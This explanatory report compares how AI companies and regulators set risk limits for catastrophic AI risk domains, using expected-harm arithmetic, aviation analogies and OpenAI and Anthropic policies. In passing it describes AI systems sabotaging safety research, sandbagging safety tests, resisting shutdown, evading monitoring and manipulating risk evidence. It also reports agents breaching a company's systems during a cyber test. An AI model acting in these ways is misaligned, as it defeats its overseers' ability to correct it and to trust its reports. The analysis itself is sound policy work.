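# When should some catastrophic AI risks be held to stricter limits than others?

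## What would it mean to be equally strict about every catastrophic AI risk?

People could use advanced AI systems to make biological or chemical weapons or to attack the computer systems that societies depend on, and the AI systems could themselves escape human control. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, now publish policies on these risks. Anyone who writes such a policy has to decide how much risk is too much. A natural rule is to tolerate the same expected harm from each kind of disaster, where expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its severity.

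Some people argue for a stricter limit than this rule of equal expected harm would set when a harm is irreversible, frightens people more than its death toll would suggest, or has a probability that nobody can estimate well. Judging these arguments first requires knowing how strict the equal rule already is.

### The three domains

A risk domain is a class of catastrophic AI risk with its own threat and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its 2025 survey, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, describes three domains on which developers are converging.

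AI could make it easier to build biological and chemical weapons, which companies often group with radiological and nuclear ones. A model could supply specialised knowledge, identify new agents or improve a production method. Developers worry most that people with few resources will gain abilities that only a handful of well-resourced actors used to have. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this as intentional misuse by humans with a direct pathway to harm. A model can contribute to this harm without malfunctioning if it is good at what the attacker asks it to do.

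Cyberattack is also mainly a problem of misuse. AI could help attackers find weaknesses in software, write code to exploit them and attack critical infrastructure, perhaps several systems at once. Attackers already do much of this without AI, so what matters is how much AI adds. Much of the harm would be economic. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. A cyberattack could do that much damage while killing far fewer than 1,000 people.

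Loss of control, which requires no human attacker, covers AI systems that act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct, including systems that sabotage later safety work. For example, a system might pursue an objective that emerged during training and that nobody programmed. The Forum calls this domain "advanced autonomous behavior" and includes in it systems that improve themselves faster than any governance can follow. Weapons and cyberattacks have historical precedents, but the Forum regards this third domain as entirely novel, without established methods of assessment.

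### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and a severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

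AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that these thresholds use ability as a proxy for risk. Developers can test what a model is able to do far more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. But ability is only a rough guide to risk, because the same ability is more dangerous when many malicious people have access to it and less dangerous when society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues (2024) also found that companies setting these thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether an ability could cause great harm and to neglect how likely that harm was, which can make the thresholds too strict.

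Koessler and colleagues propose deriving the capability threshold from a risk threshold. A company or regulator first states the risk threshold, then builds a risk model that maps the pathways from an AI model's abilities to deaths and damage, through events such as the theft of the model or a terrorist group's acquisition of a weapon. It uses this map to find the level of ability at which risk would pass the risk threshold without safeguards, and sets the capability threshold there. Mapping every pathway is not feasible for a general-purpose technology, so they suggest starting with a few key scenarios. They also want the result to inform the capability threshold but not fully determine it, since estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

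### The equal rule as a formula

Let T be the expected harm that a regulator tolerates in a domain and H the severity of the harm. Let k be the adjustment factor, the number of times stricter the domain's limit is than equal expected harm requires. The tolerated probability is then

p = T / (k × H)

This only rearranges the definition of expected harm. If a domain has a single bad outcome, its expected harm is p × H, which the limit caps at T / k. With k = 1 everywhere, all domains are allowed the same expected harm. Setting k to 10 in one domain cuts its allowed expected harm to a tenth, and a k below 1 makes its limit laxer than the equal rule.

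Suppose that in each domain T is 100 expected deaths a year and k is 1. Suppose also that a catastrophic cyberattack would kill 1,000 people, a biological attack 10 million, and a loss of control 8 billion, roughly everyone alive. These figures are illustrative. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the regulator ignored severity and allowed the same probability, 1 in 100,000 a year, in every domain.

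| Risk domain | Severity (H), in deaths | Tolerated yearly probability (p) | About once in | Expected deaths a year if p were 0.00001 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 years | 0.01 |
| Biological weapons | 10 million | 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 100 |
| Loss of control | 8 billion | 0.0000000125 | 80 million years | 80,000 |

This regulator is equally strict about loss of control and cyberattacks, even though the probability it allows for loss of control is 8 million times lower, because a limit's strictness depends on how little expected harm it tolerates. Many limits that seem to treat risks unequally are equally strict by this measure.

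A limit that sounds severe can also be laxer than the equal rule. If loss of control would kill 8 billion people, a limit of one in a million a year allows 8,000 expected deaths a year. That makes k = 0.0125, so the limit is 80 times laxer than the equal rule.

The biological figure also shows how a risk threshold turns into a capability threshold. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year that some group attempts an attack of this size. A limit of 0.00001 then allows the model to add one percentage point to the group's chance of success, so the capability threshold should be the level of biological skill that would add that much without safeguards. Now suppose attackers attempt a cyberattack of the size in the table ten times a year. The limit of 0.1 also allows the model to add about one percentage point to the chance of success in each attempt, even though it is 10,000 times higher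 than the biological limit.

Two of the inputs, T and H, are open to question. T sets how strict the whole scheme is, and being equally strict about every domain doesn't determine its value. If T were 1 instead of 100, every probability in the table would fall by a factor of 100 and the domains would still be equal. H is harder to set because real domains contain many outcomes of different sizes, and the limit applies to their sum. If there were also a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a cyberattack that killed 5 million people, that alone would use up 50 of the 100 expected deaths, and the tolerated probability of the 1,000-death attack would fall to 0.05. People also disagree about H. A regulator who thought that a loss of control would kill 80 million people would tolerate a probability 100 times higher than the one in the table, with k still at 1.

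### The case for equality

The main argument for keeping k at 1 is consistency. Risk thresholds can use the same unit for different risks, such as expected deaths for both cyber and biological risks. Koessler and colleagues argue that a regulator can then set the thresholds at the same level, which leads to a consistent allocation of safety resources. Capability thresholds can't be compared this way. A company might set one threshold at a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network and another at a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Nobody can tell from the wording which threshold allows more risk, so the company may be a hundred times stricter in one domain than in the other without anyone having decided that it should be.

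Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a company could get the same benefit without thresholds, by estimating the risks and spending accordingly. Their argument depends on measuring the risks in a common unit.

This is a good argument against accidental differences, but a much weaker one against deliberate differences. A regulator who announces k = 3 for one domain, measured in expected deaths, and gives a reason for it is not being inconsistent in the way that worries Koessler and colleagues. Equality is therefore best treated as the default, and whoever wants a different k has to justify it.

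Existing guidance allows either equal or unequal limits. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies for the risk-management organisation SaferAI, using criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion calls for clear risk tolerances in each domain, "though they need not differ between risk domains". None of the twelve companies expressed its tolerance as severity times probability, so nobody can calculate a company's k from its published policy.

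The common unit is also harder to find than the argument suggests. Stelling and colleagues themselves mention that a company could state its cyber tolerance as economic damage and its biological and chemical tolerance as a number of deaths. Those tolerances can't be called equal until someone sets an exchange rate between money and lives. Treating the two marks in the UK's risk register as equivalent, which its compilers may not have intended, gives a rate of tens of millions of pounds per death. Halving that rate would halve the economic damage allowed by a cyber limit of 100 expected deaths. Other harms can't be converted at all. Ziosi and colleagues list the erosion of trust and violations of rights among the effects of frontier AI, and they treat adding up such unlike harms as an unsolved problem. The equal rule works best where the harm is death, and less well in the cyber domain, where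 much of the harm takes other forms.

### How wide is a domain?

Equal limits per domain also depend on how the domains are divided, as the US rules for commercial rocket launches show. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses these launches, used to set a separate limit of 30 expected casualties per million launches for each of three hazards to the public: falling debris, the release of toxic substances, and the blast wave from an explosion. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit of 100 per million for all three hazards together. The new limit was more than three times each of the old ones, but the old ones added up to 90 per million, so the total risk that a launch could impose on the public barely changed.

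The new rule did change which launches could go ahead. In December 2015, while the old rule was still in force, SpaceX wanted to fly a Falcon 9 rocket and land its first stage back at Cape Canaveral. According to the FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* (2016), the expected casualties were 86 per million even after the evacuation of visitors and non-essential staff, and almost all of that risk came from debris. The debris risk was nearly three times the limit for debris, but the total was within the combined limit of 100 that the Air Force already used. The FAA granted a waiver on condition that the total stayed within 100. The combined limit is still in force, according to *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

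In a later case, the FAA had applied a single limit of 1 in 10,000 to the launch and reentry of SpaceX's Starship combined, because it classed the flights as suborbital. Orbital missions get a separate limit of 1 in 10,000 for each phase. After SpaceX petitioned for a change, the FAA raised Starship's combined limit to 2 in 10,000, provided that neither phase exceeded 1 in 10,000.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that, other things equal, a threshold should be lower the fewer scenarios it covers, since a narrow category makes up a smaller part of the overall risk. This matters for AI because nobody has settled how to divide the domains. If a regulator allows biological weapons 100 expected deaths a year and chemical weapons another 100, weapons as a whole get 200, and k for the combined domain is 0.5. OpenAI's policy divides the risks of autonomous AI into several subcategories, including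 autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards. If four subcategories each got a full allowance, k for loss of control would fall to 0.25, even though each limit would look equal to the rest. A regulator can avoid this by setting the tolerated harm for a whole domain first and then dividing it.

The strictness of a limit also depends on the period it covers. Koessler and colleagues note that twelve months would suit the business calendar, but that developing a biological weapon may take several years and so fall outside that period. A one-year window could therefore make the biological limit laxer than it appears. Comparing limits can also mislead because cyber risk exists without AI, while loss-of-control risk does not. For risks that AI adds to, Koessler and colleagues would usually set the threshold on the absolute increase AI causes, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks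 is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The FAA's rocket rule states its combined limit to one significant digit, so a launch with 149 expected casualties per million rounds down to 100 and passes. ACTA, a firm that builds risk-analysis tools, objected that this raised the limit to 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the difference between 100 and 149 was meaningless given the uncertainty in the estimates. Even for the Delta II, which had launched 227 times, valid methods had put the probability of failure anywhere from under 2% to over 4%. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, so an argument for a k of 1.5 would be hard to distinguish in practice from an argument for no departure, and only much larger factors are worth disputing.

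### What the baseline leaves out

Equal expected harm considers only harm, but a regulator also has to weigh other things, including benefits. The biological skill that could help a poisoner also helps people who develop drugs, and Koessler and colleagues would allow a higher threshold where benefits are greater. Maritime regulators have tried to quantify this tradeoff by using aviation to work out how much benefit to society should be required for each expected death, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. Benefits may also differ across the domains. It is hard to name anything that people gain from a system that resists correction, although the autonomy that makes such a system possible is very valuable to them.

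The formula also omits the cost of reducing a risk. Many industries account for this cost by setting a limit on risk that applies whatever the cost, and requiring further reductions below that limit until the expense is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

Estimates of AI risk are also uncertain, because there are few past incidents to count and most figures come from modelling and expert judgement. The equal rule makes this problem worse for the most severe risks, because it sets their limits at probabilities too low to check against experience. Thirty years without a 1,000-death cyberattack would be fair evidence that the yearly probability is below 0.1, since a probability of 0.1 would give only about a 4% chance of going that long without one. But nobody could wait long enough to show in the same way that the yearly probability of losing control is below 0.0000000125. Koessler and colleagues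 advise people who fear a missed danger more than a false alarm to set the threshold lower, as a margin of safety. A regulator can build that margin into k, or leave k at 1 and compare a pessimistic estimate of the probability with the limit.

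## Where do AI companies and regulators treat the domains unequally today?

Applying the equal rule requires estimates of probability and severity for each domain. Frontier AI companies have written their policies without good estimates of either, and those policies treat the domains differently. OpenAI requires a safeguard for cyber ability that it doesn't require for biological ability. Anthropic has thresholds for weapons and for AI systems that act on their own, but none for cyberattacks. Some of these differences exist because one disaster would be larger than another. The companies give other reasons for some differences and leave a few unexplained.

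### How much harm counts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on catastrophic risk, applies the same definition of severe harm to every domain. A harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach, but the company has since said it will revise the framework.

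The legal bar is much lower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The same threshold applies to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to harmful manipulation and to loss of control.

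Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It does not define the term with a figure.

A legal floor determines which harms a company has to consider, but doesn't limit how probable those harms may be. An attack that kills 100 people and one that kills 10 million are both above the floor, so using the same floor for every domain doesn't make a law equally strict about all of them.

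The floors also imply exchange rates between money and lives, as the UK's risk register does. OpenAI's legal policy sets $1 billion alongside 50 deaths, or $20 million per death, while its own policy sets hundreds of billions of dollars alongside thousands of casualties, or roughly $100 million per casualty. If each pair is treated as equivalent, economic damage counts for about a fifth as much in OpenAI's own policy as in its legal one, which makes its own policy laxer about cyberattacks that destroy wealth without killing anyone.

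The words "single incident" have a similar effect. If a model helped 5,000 criminals steal $1 million each, the total damage would be $5 billion, but no single theft would come near the legal threshold. Harm spread across many small incidents is more typical of cybercrime than of biological weapons.

The laws and the company policies cover much the same domains, but this overlap isn't independent evidence that those are the right domains. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

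### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI gives its closest attention to abilities that create a risk meeting five criteria. There must be an identifiable causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The threat must plausibly meet the threshold for severe harm. The outcome must be new, meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or that it cannot feasibly be repaired.

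A harm meets the last criterion if it is either immediate or irreversible. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and power stations for a week could therefore qualify, even though engineers would eventually restore them. The criterion doesn't make limits stricter for irreversible harms than for immediate ones that can be repaired.

Because OpenAI requires that a risk be measurable, it places several parts of the loss-of-control problem in a lower tier of "research categories". These include the abilities to act for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperform on safety tests, replicate and resist shutdown, and undermine safeguards. These categories have no High or Critical levels of their own, although finding one of these abilities can change what OpenAI requires elsewhere. OpenAI says its threat models for long-range autonomy and autonomous replication are still immature.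 This uncertainty has postponed a formal limit, though many people would consider it a reason for a stricter one.

Three categories passed all five tests, and OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

| Category | High level | What OpenAI requires at High | Critical level |
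|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic training to create known threats | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out novel attacks when given only a goal |
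| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

At the Critical level, OpenAI must follow the same rule in all three categories and halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The clearest difference in the table is the extra requirement for cyber ability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, notes that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI reasons that a model that is good at breaking into computers and can act for long periods without direction might get around the systems that restrict and monitor it. The company could then lose its ability to track and reduce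 every other risk.

This is a good reason for the extra safeguard, but it doesn't require a k above 1. If a cyber-capable model makes biological misuse and loss of control more likely, the estimate for cyber ability should include that added harm. The equal rule would then tighten the limit by itself.

The identical rule at the Critical level is harder to interpret. OpenAI writes that the worst class of new biological threat could cause millions of deaths. For cyber, it mentions catastrophe from attacks on military or industrial systems but gives no figure. Suppose the biological disaster would kill 5 million people and the cyber disaster 5,000. If OpenAI halted development at the same probability of disaster in both cases, it would be 1,000 times stricter about cyber. But many more people could carry out attacks with a cyber-capable model, so the probability of disaster at the Critical level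 may be far higher in cyber, and the two halts could be equally strict. The framework doesn't give the numbers needed to determine whether they are.

### The Astra case

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level in August 2026, to Astra, a model in development. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. Its announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), described stricter security for work on the model and a pause in internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model's development specifically because of cyber concerns.

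OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the Astra finding and an earlier incident as reasons for slowing down. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of cyber ability. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI afterwards stopped some training of its latest models, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. At the time of publication, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research.

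By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the finding. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also linked several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier, after putting new security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

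The finding also affected the release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In tests designed to trick the model into helping, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The company first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company conceded the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the release on 4 September, four weeks after the first announcement.

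The framework calls for a halt, but OpenAI paused only parts of the work and continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company as slowing development, as its framework required. OpenAI could reply that the halt lasts only until it has specified Critical safeguards, and that it specified them quickly. Its September post says the safeguards must robustly prevent malicious people from using Astra for serious attacks, and must detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. But the post sets no measurable standard for success. The framework had left the Critical standard unwritten, and OpenAI published its requirements only when it already had a model that needed them.

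The response was still more severe than OpenAI's response to biological ability. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, the company set out plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls. OpenAI says it applied the same principle to Astra, but its account of the biological case doesn't mention a pause in training.

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models with High ability and during development for models with Critical ability, so a Critical model should get a harsher response in either domain. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, so no biological case exists to compare with it. Its treatment therefore doesn't show that OpenAI is stricter about cyber than about biology. A fairer comparison with biology uses the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber, which it deployed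 in February 2026. At that level, the written rules for the two domains differ only in the safeguards against misalignment.

The safeguards also can't show which domain has the stricter limit. In the tests of Astra, the model failed to refuse 8.5% of harmful cyber requests, a figure that doesn't account for other layers of protection. Under the severities used above, a biological attack would kill 5 million people, 1,000 times as many as the 5,000 killed by a cyberattack. The same failure rate could therefore leave a tolerable cyber risk but an intolerable biological one, unless biological attackers were correspondingly rarer.

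### Anthropic's four thresholds

Two of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections to such models, which include filters that block dangerous exchanges, vetting of users exempted from those filters, and security against theft of the model.

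The higher threshold covers new weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of the world's few leading specialists to develop a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic then plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

Anthropic rewrote this second threshold in May 2026, saying that it wanted to follow the threat more closely. The earlier version, quoted in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, applied to models that could "significantly help" a team and to weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new version covers smaller disasters, but it requires a model that can replace scarce experts, which sounds like a higher level of ability. Without a probability for either version,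 a reader can't tell whether the limit became stricter or laxer.

One of the other two thresholds applies to AI systems that organisations rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For these systems, Anthropic mainly plans to publish its assessment of their abilities, their tendencies and the remaining risk. The other threshold applies to AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, with AI research as the main test. It has the longest list of measures, including unusually ambitious security research, systematic checks of the model's behaviour and review by at least one outside expert.

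Anthropic also recommends an industry-wide standard for each threshold, though it doesn't promise to meet these standards unilaterally. For known weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The argument should cover well-resourced groups for new weapons, and for automated research it should cover the most capable states and the developer's own employees, including the chief executive.

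The standards get stricter as the attackers get stronger and the possible harm gets larger. Anthropic doesn't specify how large an increase counts as "significantly" more likely. If it means a proportional increase, a model that doubled a one-in-a-million risk would fail, and so would one that doubled a one-in-a-hundred risk, although the second would add 10,000 times as much probability.

Under the standard for automated research, developers should also provide better evidence. Anthropic argues that by the time this standard applies, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate it, so developers should consider the possibility that much of their key evidence is unreliable. This is a reason to treat loss of control differently regardless of its severity, because a pathogen can't falsify laboratory results. It supports a wider margin for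 error the more of the evidence an AI could have influenced.

### The missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The February report's appendix on how Anthropic selects threats doesn't explicitly explain why the company left cyberattacks out. It mentions them only when describing Anthropic's other work to monitor how attackers use its models and develop defences.

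The criteria in the appendix partly explain how Anthropic chooses which threats to study. It looks for threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, sometimes by roughly estimating expected harm and sometimes by reasoning informally. It also considers whether AI clearly adds to the risk, whether the scenario is plausible given history, whether there would be early warning, and whether work on one threat would help with others. The company prefers to study a few threats well rather than spread its effort over many.

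Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic argues that people can build defences against cyberattacks, but that robust defences against biological and chemical weapons are difficult to build. For new weapons, it says it is hard to see how AI-assisted countermeasures could outweigh the added danger, "unlike in some other domains such as cyberoffense". It also expects little early warning of a biological attack.

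A software company that learns of a flaw can send a repair to millions of computers, and defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find the flaws first. Nothing comparable exists for a new pathogen. These facts lower the expected harm from cyberattacks, which justifies giving cyber less attention even under the equal rule.

These reasons are a weaker justification for having no cyber threshold at all. A capability threshold is meant to catch a risk that is small now but may become large as models improve. Anthropic can rank cyber below biology and still name a level of cyber ability that would change its plans. Its preference for a short list could explain not naming one, but only if it expects cyber risk to remain well below the other threats.

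Astra makes that expectation harder to defend. Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been relatively rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. A model that breaks into hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance is such a reason. Anthropic is also interested in how threats affect one another, which supports a cyber threshold if OpenAI is right that a cyber-capable model could disable the safeguards against everything else. Anthropic's best defence is its high floor for harm. An attack that did $300 billion of damage would be severe in OpenAI's framework without destabilising the world. Anthropic may doubt that a cyberattack could do much worse, but it hasn't published that argument.

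### Anthropic's expected-harm arithmetic

The February report does compare expected harm between two threats. Anthropic considers automated research the threat most likely to transform the world, and says the value at stake could be a multiple of that in any other threat it discusses. It then describes sabotage that makes such a catastrophe 50% more likely, and says the expected harm from the sabotage is about half that from the catastrophe itself.

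If the catastrophe has probability P without sabotage and severity H, its expected harm is P × H. Sabotage raises the probability to 1.5 × P, which increases the expected harm by 0.5 × P × H, or half the original amount.

This is the harm if the sabotage happens. A complete estimate multiplies it by the probability of sabotage, q, so the expected harm is q × 0.5 × P × H. If q is 10%, that is 5% of the expected harm from the catastrophe. Anthropic's figure is therefore a reason to take sabotage seriously, but it can't justify equally strict limits for the two threats today.

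By the same arithmetic, if P is 2%, one act of sabotage adds one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe, so its expected harm is a hundredth of the catastrophe's. With k at 1, the equal rule would allow sabotage a probability 100 times that of the catastrophe, even if Anthropic is right that the sabotage is irreversible. Anyone who wants a stricter limit because sabotage is irreversible has to show that the estimate left something out.

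### Which differences have a reason

OpenAI and Anthropic both prioritize biological weapons over chemical ones, mostly because of their severity. OpenAI runs biological tests first and uses them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category, because biological threats could do more harm. Anthropic adds that attackers would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to cause catastrophic harm in total, which would give the authorities a chance to notice. The heavier safeguards for automated research also fit the equal rule, given what Anthropic believes is at stake.

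Nuclear and radiological weapons could be as destructive as biological ones, yet they get less attention in both companies' policies. The stated reason is that AI adds less to the risk. Anthropic argues that knowledge would speed up the development of biological and chemical weapons much more than nuclear ones, because the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is a lack of materials. OpenAI makes a similar point and adds that it can't fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The argument about materials concerns the probability of harm, so it belongs in the equal rule. Secrecy makes the risk harder to measure but doesn't reduce it.

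OpenAI gives a practical reason for its treatment of manipulation too. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns persuasion to other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. OpenAI explains in its legal framework that monitoring after release often works better against influence operations than testing before release. That is a reason to choose a different safeguard, but it does not show how much harm from manipulation OpenAI would accept.

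Anthropic defends one difference that points towards a laxer limit. As of February, it had not extended its strongest filters to all the uses that might contribute to new biological weapons, although these could be worse than known ones. It said that its models weren't yet capable enough to pose a high risk, and that blocking every relevant use could seriously slow beneficial research in the life sciences. It openly acknowledged that it wasn't sure any way of making the risk very low would be worth the harm to society. The equal rule doesn't take the benefits of such research into account.

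*People must remain in control of the future* (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, 30 November 2026) comes closest to deliberately treating the domains unequally. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and its stated reasons are individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future. If people value that control for its own sake, and a count of deaths omits it, a stricter limit on loss of control could be justified even where the domains' expected deaths are equal. This reason alone doesn't determine how much stricter the limit should be.

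OpenAI's treatment of self-improvement is harder to explain. The High level for self-improvement requires only security controls, while the High level for cyber also requires safeguards against misalignment. Yet a model at the High level for self-improvement would do the work of an engineer throughout the company, with many chances to interfere with safety research. OpenAI describes this level as an early milestone for preparing larger investments. A separate provision partly closes the gap by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for a model that is High in any category and can also act for long periods without direction. The framework doesn't explain why self-improvement must be combined with this autonomy before misalignment safeguards are required, when cyber ability alone is enough.

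Without published probabilities, nobody can compute k for any of these documents. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and that wording is compatible with being stricter about either biology or cyber. Suppose that after those safeguards, the yearly probability was 1 in 100,000 for a biological attack that killed 5 million people and 1 in 1,000 for a cyberattack that killed 5,000. OpenAI would be accepting 50 expected deaths a year from biological attacks and 5 from cyberattacks, so it would be ten times stricter about cyber. If the biological probability was 1 in 10 million instead, OpenAI would be accepting half an expected death a year from biological attacks, so it would be ten times stricter about biology.

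The companies could narrow this range by publishing their estimates. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its published risk tiers describe only abilities. Anthropic says it has no consensus on the probability of a catastrophe from automated research. Even a range of estimates for each domain would let outsiders see whether a company is ten times stricter about one risk than another, and ask why.

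## How can a principled reason be told from a rationalization?

AI companies publish no probabilities that would show how strict their limits are, so outsiders have to judge the reasons the companies give. Some of these reasons may be rationalizations, meaning that the limit was chosen on other grounds, such as cost or a release date. Outsiders can't see a company's motives, so the five tests below rely on evidence they can see, such as what a reason implies, when the company announced it and where else the company applies it.

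### Five tests

A reason passes the omission test if the estimate of expected harm leaves out the feature that the reason depends on. Suppose a regulator sets k at 10 for biological weapons because a pandemic could kill millions of people. The equal rule already sets a lower probability limit for deadlier attacks, so dividing that limit by 10 because of the same deaths counts them twice. Sometimes the regulator's estimate leaves out a feature that a good estimate would include. If the regulator has counted only the deaths in a pandemic's first year, the best remedy is to count the later ones too, though a higher k could compensate until someone does.

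The generality test is whether a company or regulator applies a reason everywhere it holds. A company might be stricter about biology because it can't estimate the probability of an attack. The probability of losing control of an AI is at least as hard to estimate, so the company should be stricter there too or explain the difference. OpenAI has done the reverse for long-range autonomy, citing immature threat models as part of its reason for having no formal limit.

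A reason passes the size test if it implies a direction for k and at least a rough size. A company that says it takes a risk "especially seriously" could have a k of 2 or of 2,000. A regulator, by contrast, might believe that losing control of the future would be bad in itself, apart from any deaths. If the regulator judges this loss to be as bad as the deaths, the total harm is twice what a count of deaths shows, so k is 2. A k of 100 would require judging the loss to be 99 times as bad as the deaths, and most people could say whether they believe that. A rough size is enough because estimates of AI risk are so uncertain.

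The timing test is whether the company settled on the reason before it knew the result. Suppose a company says that any model scoring above 60% on a biology exam needs stronger safeguards. Its new model scores 62%, and the company then notices that several questions are flawed. The flaws may be real, but the company might never have looked for them if the model had scored 58%. If it checks its exams only after unwelcome results, its corrections will nearly always loosen the limit.

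The impartiality test is whether people who bear the risk and gain nothing from the decision would accept the reason. Suppose a company wants k to be 0.5 for cyberattacks because its model also helps defenders. Its customers may agree, since they get the help. A better judge would be the manager of a small hospital that runs old software, can't afford the model and would be an easy target. The manager would prefer less risk anyway, so the test is whether the argument is still convincing from the hospital's position, given the evidence. Self-interest can also favour strictness, as when a leading company supports a limit that its smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

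A reason offered in bad faith can still be sound. Suppose a company that sells access to its models tries to hurt its competitors by calling for strict limits on models that anyone can download. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, whatever the company's main motive. When a reason fails on timing or impartiality, someone without the same interest should check it, but the failure doesn't refute it. However, a reason doesn't support a different k if the estimate already includes the feature it cites, even when the person offering it is sincere.

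### Choosing the criteria after seeing the candidates

The timing and generality tests draw on psychological experiments about hiring. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies in which people chose between job or college candidates who differed in gender or race as well as in qualifications. In one study, men chose between two applicants to a construction company, one with more education and the other with more experience. When the men didn't know the applicants' gender, about three-quarters preferred the more educated one. About as many did when that applicant was a man, but fewer than half did when she was a woman.

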